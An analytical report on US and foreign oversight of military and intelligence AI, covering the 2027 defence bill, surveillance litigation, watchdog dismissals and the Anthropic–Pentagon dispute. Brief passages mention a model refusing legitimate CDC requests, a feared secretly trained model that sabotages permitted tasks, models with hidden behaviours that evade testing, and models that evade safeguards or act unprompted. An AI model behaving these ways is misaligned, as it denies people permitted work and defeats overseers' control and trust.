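Neither version is final. In the *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary*, the committee's Democrats had praised its bill as bipartisan work. The full House then passed its version mainly on party lines, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). In the Senate, a vote to begin debate failed on 14 July by 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, Democrats voted against it, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited Trump's military action against Iran and the size of the budget.

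Negotiators do not appear to have published an agreed text of the 2027 defence authorisation bill by early December, so the latest public versions remain the two from the summer, one passed by the House and one from the Senate committee. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing those two versions in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still calling for AI limits in the final act.

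The Senate committee's text can still become law even if the full Senate never votes on it separately. In several recent years, negotiators have combined the House's bill with the Senate committee's and sent both chambers the result. If they fail to finish before the new Congress begins in January, both bills expire and Democrats will write the next drafts.

### A bill on suppliers

In October 2026 Gillibrand and the Republican senator Jim Banks proposed a bill that would make large AI suppliers report to the Pentagon. It covers companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, according to Vincent. The bill would set deadlines for reporting incidents and require companies to describe their security practices and who has access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves, which a thief would need to copy the model). Companies would also have to disclose cases in which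 a model evaded its safeguards or acted without instructions. Every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate.

The Banks–Gillibrand bill may be further along than new bills usually are. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the U.S. defence bill that the committee sent to the full Senate in June, has a section with almost the same name, "Insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large artificial intelligence contractors", so some version of the idea is probably already in the negotiations.

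The bill would be of limited use to a legislator who wants to restrain the agencies, because it covers the companies and not the agencies that buy from them. A supplier would have to report that its model had acted strangely, but nobody would have to report that an agency had used a well-behaved model to profile citizens. The suppliers' reports would at least exist inside the Pentagon, where a committee that knew about them could ask for them.

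### Did these limits need a new majority?

Democrats wrote most of a major set of proposed limits on military AI without first winning a majority. The Republican-controlled Senate Armed Services Committee accepted the framework in June 2026. The Arms Control Association traces most of it to a bill that Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, had introduced two days earlier with Chris Coons. Much of the rest came from a bill by Mark Kelly, another Democrat.

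The Republicans did not give up much. Several of the requirements restate a directive that has applied to commanders since 2012, and the same text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. The Republicans also had their own quarrel with the department. Field describes both versions of the bill as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, after disputes about the Iran war and the dismissal of senior officers. Legislators of the president's party can resent being ignored as much as his opponents do. Agreeing to a provision in committee also commits legislators to little, since negotiators can remove it months later with little publicity.

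Democrats did not treat the AI provisions as decisive either. Kelly voted against the bill, even though it contained his own proposal, because of the bill's cost and the way Trump had gone to war. The Senate Democrats who blocked debate in July held up the AI limits along with everything else. Legislators, like voters choosing a president, had one vote on a package in which AI was a small item.

The new majority will probably matter most in enforcing rules after they are written. Republicans agreed that the Pentagon should keep records of how its systems select targets, but they may be less willing to demand those records from a Republican administration after a strike goes wrong. A Democratic committee chair has more reason to demand them and, from January, will be able to subpoena them. But if Democrats use AI failures mainly to attack Trump, Republicans may stop supporting limits they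 accepted when the issue drew little public attention, and Congress cannot override a veto without their votes.

The committee's next draft, due in mid-2027, will allow an unusually clean comparison with the June 2026 text, because many of the same senators will be writing about the same subject under the same president, but with Democrats in charge. The comparison will be most useful on surveillance, where the 2026 text fell short of what several Democrats had asked for. If a Democratic committee also leaves out the stricter language, then the Republican majority was not what kept it out in 2026.

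## Courts, inspectors and independent oversight bodies

From January 2027 Democratic committee chairs can demand an agency's records, but voters could take that power away two years later. Judges, inspectors general (officials inside a department who investigate it and report to Congress) and review boards don't stand for election. They can hold an agency to a rule between elections and uncover what voters would need to know to judge a president. But a newly elected president can remove some of them. By the end of January 2025 Trump had dismissed about 17 inspectors general and three of the four members of PCLOB, the board that reviews counterterrorism programmes.

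### Suing over a secret programme

Suppose a man in Ohio who emails a business partner in Istanbul suspects that the NSA has run a language model over his messages. If he sued, arguing that this was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment, his case would probably end before any judge considered what the model did.

Anyone who challenges a security agency's programme in a US federal court must first show standing, which means proving that the programme has injured them or is about to. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 because their work involved talking to people abroad whom the NSA was likely to target. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they lacked standing. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that the plaintiffs' fears depended on five guesses: that the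 government would target their contacts, choose Section 702 to do it, get the surveillance court's approval, succeed in collecting messages, and pick up the plaintiffs' own messages among them. Some plaintiffs had flown abroad to talk in person instead, but Alito said that people can't establish standing by spending money to avoid an injury they only fear. Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that the interception was very likely and that courts often act on reasonable probabilities.

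Someone challenging an agency's use of AI must make a sixth guess, that the agency ran a model over the messages. If each guess had an independent 80% chance of being right (an invented figure), all five would be right 33% of the time and all six 26%. The bigger problem for the man in Ohio is that the government keeps the evidence for every guess secret.

A leak can show plaintiffs what the government did to them, as it did for the ACLU in its suit over phone records. Anthropic didn't need a leak to sue the government, because it already knew what the Pentagon had done to it.

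Plaintiffs with evidence may still lose to the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep information out of court if revealing it would harm national security. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), three Muslim men from southern California said the FBI had paid an informer to record people in their mosques. They had unusually good evidence, since the informer had gone public. FISA lets judges examine surveillance evidence in private, and an appeals court had ruled that this procedure replaced the privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, but it left open whether the case had to end and sent it back to the lower courts.

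In 2017 an appeals court let the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sue over the NSA's scanning of internet traffic, because Wikimedia's traffic was so large and widespread that the NSA had plausibly copied some of it. Four years later the same court ended the case because the NSA could not defend itself without revealing secrets. In a case about AI, the government could likewise claim that a model's instructions, sources and error rate are secret. Some of that information would help a foreign spy, but a judge needs to see the error rate to decide whether the search was reasonable.

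### The Hasbajrami case

Criminal defendants have a better chance of challenging surveillance than civil plaintiffs do, because prosecutors must tell them when evidence against them comes from FISA surveillance. In *Clapper*, the government's lawyers assured the Supreme Court that prosecutors gave this notice for Section 702 surveillance. Prosecutors had not been doing so, and the Justice Department changed its practice only after the discrepancy came out.

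Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent resident of the United States, was one of the first to benefit. Police arrested him in September 2011 as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan, and he pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. He was already serving a 15-year sentence when the government revealed that some of its evidence came from Section 702, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026). The FBI had searched its Section 702 databases for his emails dozens of times in 2011, the ACLU (2026) notes.

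An appeals court ruled in 2019 that the government could collect such emails without a warrant, but that searching them for an American's messages was a separate act that also had to be reasonable. In *U.S. v. Hasbajrami* (2025), Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York ruled that the FBI had needed a warrant to search them. No court had required a warrant for these searches before. She did not accept that getting one would have delayed the agents, because they had searched over many months.

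Hasbajrami gained nothing from the ruling because the judge let prosecutors keep the evidence, finding that the agents had followed court-approved rules in good faith. Four presidential elections took place between the searches and the ruling.

The appeals court heard the case again in April 2026 and does not appear to have ruled yet. Even if it agrees with DeArcy Hall, the FBI could probably keep searching, because the surveillance court held in 2024 that no warrant is necessary. The main effect of such a ruling, as the Congressional Research Service explains, would be to let trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont exclude the results. Exclusion would matter little to an analyst who does not expect a search to lead to a trial.

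AI would make such a case harder to bring. DeArcy Hall's ruling covers searches that use a term linked to an American, and a question to a language model may not contain such a term. Prosecutors may also struggle to tell defendants where the evidence came from. If a model's summary of 10,000 messages led agents to a suspect, the agency may not know which messages mattered unless it kept a detailed log.

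### What the surveillance court can examine

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is the only court that regularly reviews how agencies search this material. The chief justice assigns 11 federal judges to it for up to seven years, and no president can dismiss them.

The court has ruled on automated tools at least twice. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a student article in the *Texas Law Review*, reconstructs the rulings from heavily redacted opinions. In 2023 the NSA changed its rules so that "processing" no longer counts as a query. Processing covers anything a machine does by itself to identify, label or organise messages, as long as it does not show them to a person or use them in an investigation. The court approved the change because it thought privacy is at risk only when somebody inspects the information or something acts on it. Software that automatically put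 an American on a no-fly list would count as acting on it. In 2024 the court approved a CIA system that mines messages as they arrive but returns results only when an analyst runs a query.

According to the article's educated guess, both tools resemble a search engine with a language model inside. An ordinary search finds messages that contain the words an analyst types. A model can instead turn every message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, do the same with the analyst's question, and return the messages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Under the court's approach, turning the messages into numbers is processing, and returning messages to the analyst is a query.

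A clear advantage of this division is that a person must justify each query before seeing any data. The article concludes that analysts will have to stay in charge for now, because an AI system would struggle to justify a query without first looking at the data.

Patel (2026) is less reassured, arguing in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that AI could weaken safeguards for Americans' data. A model asked who is organising a protest can pick out someone who never used the word "protest". Because nobody typed that person's name, the extra rules for searches about Americans may not apply. Agencies also replace Americans' names in intelligence reports with labels such as "USP1", and an analyst who wants the name must ask for it in writing. A model might work out the name from context without any written request. Patel also expects the five-year limit on keeping unreviewed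 data to weaken, because a model can mark huge numbers of messages as reviewed and potentially useful.

Patel describes ways the rules could fail but gives no example of an agency using a model like this. The nearest evidence is a secret ruling of 17 March 2026 that renewed the court's approval of Section 702 for a year. The judge objected to tools that agencies had built to help analysts process messages, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in The American Prospect (2026). The Brennan Center, also relying on press reports, says the FBI had a new filter similar to the one it had disabled, and that the NSA and the CIA used such tools too. Demand Progress says the government kept no audit trail of the searches. The public does not know whether any of the tools used a language model.

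Seven weeks before the ruling, Klein (2026), a former chairman of PCLOB, told senators that there was no documented case of intentional abuse of Section 702 and that the 2024 reforms were working. The first claim may still be true, because a badly designed filter can cause violations that nobody intended, but the second is harder to defend after the ruling.

Voters could not read the ruling before the midterms. The Republican chairman and the Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee had asked the administration to publish it, a commitment announced in the Office of Sen. Ron Wyden's *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026). In a letter to fellow senators, Wyden (2026) said that the administration had refused to release it by 15 May, the date they had set. The legal deadline for publication passed on 13 September,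 seven weeks before the vote. EPIC, the privacy organisation, sued for the ruling on 24 November, according to Rijo (2026), in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*. By missing the deadline, the administration has broken the law, argues Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*

The court's oversight also has gaps. It has no engineers who can go to the NSA and test a model, so it relies on what the agencies report. It can appoint outside lawyers and technical experts to argue the other side, but Goitein (2026) told the Senate that in too many cases it still hears only from the government. An article in Just Security proposed that Congress ask whether the judges have a full description of every AI system in the Section 702 programme. No court supervises surveillance under Executive Order 12333,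 the presidential order that governs most American spying abroad, or approves the agencies' purchases of commercial data. Judges may therefore never review a model that processes only data from these sources.

### Inspectors general

Inspectors general don't need to prove an injury and can ask for secret records directly, so they are well placed to check whether an agency tests its models or logs its searches.

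On the evening of 24 January 2025, the White House emailed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's Robert Storch, to say they had lost their jobs. Ronald Reagan had done something similar as a new president in 1981, when he dismissed every inspector general, though he later rehired some. In 2020 Donald Trump removed the intelligence agencies' inspector general, Michael Atkinson, who had alerted Congress to the complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. In 2022 Congress tightened the law to require a president to give it 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, but Trump gave neither in January 2025.

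Storch and seven others sued. Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them because he could give the required notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

Trump has since chosen successors for several of the posts. He nominated the lawyer Platte Moring to replace Storch. In October 2025 the Senate confirmed Christopher Fox as inspector general of the intelligence agencies. Fox was a former aide to Tulsi Gabbard, the intelligence director at the time. An inspector who used to work for the person in charge may still investigate honestly, but Congress has less reason to trust a report that finds nothing wrong.

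Some inspectors general kept their jobs and continued to publish reports. On 30 January 2025, six days after the dismissals, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported on the department's use of AI. The department had appointed a chief AI officer and written policies, but it still needed better ways to identify where it was using AI, check that its records were accurate, and ensure that each use followed privacy and civil liberties rules. The Justice Department's inspector general also kept his job, and his office published its review of the FBI's searches that October.

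Inspectors can recommend fixes, but they depend on the department to carry them out. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed most of the staff of its civil rights office, whose job included checking AI systems. Biometric Update's *Digital authoritarianism increasing as AI-enhanced surveillance reshapes federal policies under Trump* reported that by April the office had lost much of its power while the department's use of AI grew.

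### The Pentagon's test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the post in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to evaluate their own equipment, and the director reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. Hegseth cut the office to 46 people in May 2025. For fiscal 2027 the administration proposed cutting its budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

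The Senate's defence bill would give the office more AI to test. AI needs more of this testing than most equipment because a supplier can replace a model several times a year, much more often than a tank changes, and each version may fail differently.

Hegseth said the office duplicated work that the services already do. If he is right, cutting it would save money and speed up purchases. But a service that wants a system has a reason to pass it in tests, which is why Congress wanted a separate tester. The cut is only a request, and Congress decides the budget, so the new majority could restore the money, although it can't make Hegseth use it to hire machine learning experts.

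### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The five-seat Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) can read classified files and publish what it finds, but it can't stop a programme. In July 2024 it held a public forum on AI in counterterrorism. Six months later Trump dismissed its three Democratic members and kept Beth Williams, a Republican. The board needs three members to conduct oversight business (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025), so it could no longer start new projects.

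Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May 2025 that Trump had removed them illegally. An appeals court suspended Walton's order that July (D.C. Circuit, 2025). The appeal was still open in November 2026, when the Brennan Center published *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026).

Even if LeBlanc and Felten win, the board may have too few members to function. Judge Walton's order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) let Felten stay until January 2026 at the latest, and that date has passed. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but he and Williams would be one member short of a quorum unless Trump and the Senate fill another seat.

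The Supreme Court has given presidents more power to dismiss officials. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine justices ruled that Trump could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law, without giving a reason. They overruled a 1935 decision that had protected such officials. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to remove anyone who uses it. The Congressional Research Service expects officials at dozens of other agencies to lose their protection (*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). On the same day, however, the court kept it for the governors of the Federal Reserve.

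In a passage that Common Dreams quotes, Roberts wrote that an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power" may still fall outside the rule, which might help LeBlanc. PCLOB fits that description better than most agencies because it makes no regulations, sues nobody and gives orders to nobody. But the law that created the board doesn't say that a president needs a reason to remove its members. Judges could therefore rule against LeBlanc because Congress never protected him from removal, without deciding whether it could have.

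The ruling may also apply to lower-ranking staff. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that its language was exceptionally broad and could give Trump direct control over almost all federal employees. Those employees would include the career auditors who do most of an inspector general's work. The Government Accountability Office is safer because it belongs to Congress, but intelligence agencies have long resisted its audits.

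### Should a president control the watchdogs?

Roberts defended his ruling on democratic grounds. He wrote that officials whom a president can dismiss are "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*). If a president can't remove an official who does harm, voters can't fairly blame the president for the harm, and they can't remove the official either. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, adds that the power belongs to any president, so the next Democratic president will also have it.

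This argument is convincing for officials who make policy. If voters elect a president who promises to restrict a surveillance tool, the head of the NSA should not be able to refuse. The argument is much weaker for officials whose job is to tell the public what the government has done. Voters need their reports to decide whether the president deserves blame, and a president who can dismiss these officials has some control over what they report. Walton made a similar point in 2025, writing that members without protection would be "beholden to the very authority" they oversee, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*.

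In the earlier model of deterrence, a 5% chance of exposure made the expected penalty 0.5, too little to outweigh a gain of 2. If an independent inspector raised the chance to 25%, the expected penalty would be 2.5, enough to deter. An inspector who fears dismissal might leave the chance near 5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an unelected watchdog can make an election a stronger deterrent.

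Oversight bodies can be lazy, partisan or wrong, and voters can't remove them. A body that only investigates and advises poses less risk, because the president still decides the policy. Fixed terms and removal for proven misconduct would get rid of most bad inspectors without letting a president dismiss one for an unwelcome report.

### Britain's judicial commissioners

Britain makes its overseers harder to dismiss. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a judicial commissioner, usually a retired senior judge, must approve a minister's surveillance warrant before it takes effect, except in urgent cases. Commissioners serve renewable three-year terms. The prime minister can remove one early only with the approval of both houses of Parliament, or on narrow grounds such as a prison sentence.

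British rules are stricter than American ones in one respect. A British agency needs another warrant, which a commissioner must also approve, before an analyst reads the content of messages that were collected in bulk and selected because they belong to someone in Britain. A similar requirement failed on a tied vote in the US House in 2024, although it would have required probable cause, while British commissioners consider whether a search is necessary and proportionate.

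But the act defines examination as a *person* reading, looking at or listening to the material. Using a model to sort millions of messages probably does not require the extra warrant until somebody looks at the result, so Britain may have the same gap as the United States.

In 2019 the commissioners' office found serious violations at MI5, the domestic security service, which had for years held intercepted data without proper controls on copying and deletion. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had acted unlawfully. The failures were in data storage, not AI, but an agency that has lost track of its copies can't be sure which data its models use.

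Parliament has since loosened one control partly because of AI. The agencies said they needed large datasets to train machine-learning models and that the approval rules were too slow. An act of April 2024 applies lighter rules to datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Once a commissioner approves a category of data, an agency can add datasets that fit it. Three months later voters replaced the Conservative government with a Labour one, but Labour had supported the act in opposition and kept it after taking office.

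### Germany's Constitutional Court

In May 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down much of the law governing how the foreign intelligence service, the BND, monitors communications abroad. It ruled that the constitution protects the privacy of foreigners abroad from the German state. American courts don't extend the Fourth Amendment that far. The German court also required independent oversight with the power to make binding decisions. It said lawmakers may have to write basic rules for the algorithms used in automated analysis, so that an independent overseer can understand how they work.

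In 2021, parliament passed a new law creating an Independent Control Council, in which six former federal judges and prosecutors check the BND's surveillance orders in advance. A parliamentary committee elects them for 12 years, so they outlast at least two normal parliamentary terms. Angela Merkel's coalition wrote the law, but the council started work in January 2022, weeks after Olaf Scholz succeeded her. It remained in place when Friedrich Merz became chancellor in 2025. Merz's coalition promised the intelligence services wider powers, but any new law must still meet the court's conditions.

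The same court ruled on AI more directly in February 2023, in a case about police data analysis laws in two German states, Hesse and Hamburg. Hesse was using software from Palantir, the company behind Maven, to combine police databases. The judges held that analysing data which police already hold lawfully is a further intrusion on privacy and needs its own justification. They warned that people may be unable to trace how self-learning systems reach their results. The court struck down Hamburg's law immediately and required Hesse to rewrite its own.

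The German court therefore applies legal protection as soon as a machine analyses the data, whereas the American surveillance court waits until someone sees or uses the result. The German rule would be far more useful against a language model that profiles people. However, the ruling covers police and not the BND, and Hesse kept the software after changing its law.

### Canada's review agency

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency can examine secret work in any federal department. The government consults the opposition parties before appointing the agency's members for up to five years, and can't dismiss those members at will.

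Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency exists partly because of an election. In 2015 Justin Trudeau's Liberals campaigned to repair a security law that the Conservative government had just passed. They won, and in 2019 their replacement law strengthened oversight by creating the agency. The same law also gave the intelligence service, CSIS, more legal power to keep and analyse large datasets, under new controls, after a court found in 2016 that CSIS was keeping data illegally.

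The agency has already examined automated analysis in a review of how border officers use passenger data to pick out air travellers for closer checks. It found that the officers could not always justify the characteristics they treated as signs of risk, and warned that this could lead to discrimination. In January 2026 it announced a review of how security agencies use and govern AI, but it does not appear to have published the results. Its recommendations are not binding. The Liberals have governed since they created the agency, so nobody knows whether it would survive a change of governing party.

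### The exclusion in EU law

European Union law does little to constrain German intelligence agencies, because the AI Act excludes military and national security systems. EU treaties leave national security to each member state. The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not on who runs it. A company that sells the same model to hospitals and intelligence agencies must still follow the act when supplying the hospitals. The act also covers police use of AI, so governments have a reason to describe borderline work as national security.

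National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply. That is why the German court could act where Brussels could not.

### How the overseers score

The table applies the four tests to each body. For "cause", the question is whether an election helped to create or strengthen it.

| Body | Effect: has it changed practice? | Cause: did an election help? | Verification: can outsiders see its findings? | Durability: is it hard to remove? |
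|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US courts | Seldom, for secret programmes | No | Mostly | Yes |
| US surveillance court | Yes | No | Partly, often late | Yes, but much of its role depends on Section 702 |
| Inspectors general | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| PCLOB | Partly before 2025, little since | No | Partly | No |
| Pentagon test office | Unclear for AI | No | Partly | In law yes, in staff and money no |
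| British commissioners | Yes | No | Partly | Mostly |
| German court and council | Yes | No | Court yes, council partly | Yes |
| Canadian review agency | Partly | Yes | Partly | Mostly, but untested |

In the United States, the inspectors and testers best placed to examine an AI model are also the easiest overseers to remove, because they depend on the president for their jobs or budgets. They can enter an agency, read its logs and run the software. Judges are almost impossible to remove, but they usually see only what the government shows them. Germany has done more to combine access with job security. Its oversight council can inspect the files of the BND, the foreign intelligence service, and council members don't need the chancellor's approval to stay in their posts.

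## When AI companies refuse military or intelligence uses

Judges and inspectors usually examine an agency's use of AI after the fact, but the company that supplies the model can object in advance by refusing to sell it for certain purposes. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded by ordering every federal agency to stop using Claude.

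### What a supplier can control

An AI company runs the computers behind its ordinary commercial service, so it can watch for misuse, block a request, close an account or replace the model overnight. It loses most of this control on a classified network. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains the best public description of the control it keeps. Judge Rita Lin's order ruled on one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, and the government did not dispute Anthropic's account of how its technology works.

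| Limit | How it works | Does it survive on a classified network? |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy, written into the contract | The customer promises not to use the model for listed purposes | Yes, but only as a promise |
| Trained refusals | The company trains the model to decline some requests | Yes, because they are part of the model |
| Filters | Separate software scores requests and can block them | Barely: the government version recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not see, and blocked nothing |
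| Cutting off access | The company closes an account or shuts down the model | No |
| Updates | The company decides what the next model is like and whether to offer it | Partly: the agency tests each new model and can keep the old one |

The two bans that caused the dispute were in the usage policy. Anthropic could not see what Pentagon staff typed into Claude and had no technical way to enforce the bans. If an analyst had used Claude to profile citizens, the company would probably have found out only from a leak.

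Trained refusals don't depend on the customer's honesty, but they can block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem. Refusals also work only when the model can identify the task, and an analyst can paste in a thousand messages without mentioning that Americans wrote them.

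### How the dispute began

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its terms for the public and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Pentagon officials did not treat those bans as a danger at the time, and they cleared Anthropic for top secret work after vetting it for 18 months.

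In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a lawful-use clause. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded drafts by email from December to March with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. In his January AI strategy, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made the clause compulsory in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

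In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each ban. He objected to mass surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, and said that some of it is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's models are too unreliable. He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not taken up his offer of joint research to make the models more reliable.

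Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said, according to DW, that the military had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, bans on these uses would have had little effect on its plans. But officials objected to a supplier setting any limit beyond the law, even one they did not intend to cross. Late in the talks, the Pentagon offered new wording, which an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) would let the safeguards "be disregarded at will".

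Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he threatened to label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei said the threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. He refused on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

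At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred even a caterer at an army base from using Claude.

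On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. His main evidence was a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Michael also complained that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

### What the agencies did

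Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the rest of the government, suspended Claude on the day of Trump's post. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it, and the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs dropped it the following week.

A president can therefore very quickly make agencies stop using an AI tool. This is some of the clearest evidence that an elected leader can change agencies' practice, and outsiders can check it because of the lawsuit. But Trump told agencies to change suppliers and did not ask them to give up anything they did with AI.

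The Pentagon took much longer because it was using Claude in its work, including in the war with Iran that began the day after Trump's order. The department's technology chief gave its offices 180 days from 5 March, or until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 11 September Vincent reported that officials expected to move the last classified work off Claude by October.

Other officials kept working with Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model that it offered to selected partners for finding and fixing software flaws. Amodei discussed it at the White House on 17 April. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department that had just called Anthropic a threat, had begun to deploy the model.

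### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. One law, which Congress passed after a 2010 Senate report on sabotaged computer parts, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from national security systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives agencies a similar power, and challenges to its use go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

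| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Suspends Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the older law |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the designation under the 2018 law |
| 27 August | District court, California | Rules that the three measures were unlawful and blocks them permanently |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the designation under the 2018 law, 2–1 |

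In August Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. National security, Lin wrote, is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". The older law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. Lin thought Congress meant covert attacks, not a company openly insisting on a contract term. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to order contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic.

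The D.C. Circuit gave the government far more deference. In its April order, the court traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies in wartime (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). According to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in September that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the contract allowed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the designation.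 Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The courts disagreed mainly about whether testing can catch a hidden change. Both sides in California accepted that Anthropic could not alter a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The remaining concern was that the company might secretly train the next model to fail at tasks it disliked. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each model before using it and had produced no evidence that its tests were inadequate. Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao were more worried by how little anyone understands these systems. At the May hearing, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

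The judges in Washington had a reasonable technical point, since researchers have trained models with hidden behaviours that ordinary tests miss. But that point also applies to models from OpenAI or Google. The government had conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model, so the case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether officials could trust the company. Courts usually leave that judgment to the executive, but Michael's "very close" email makes it hard to believe that he had lost all trust.

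On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the judges will probably agree to a rehearing, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

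Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but other agencies can use it. Neither court said that an agency must accept a supplier's limits. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Lin's order left the Pentagon free to choose another company. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would protect its right to refuse certain uses but would not stop the Pentagon from seeking them from another supplier.

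### What OpenAI and the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of Trump's order. It had accepted a lawful-use clause but said it still barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a "social credit" system. It would run its models only in the cloud, keep its own safety software around them, and involve staff with security clearances.

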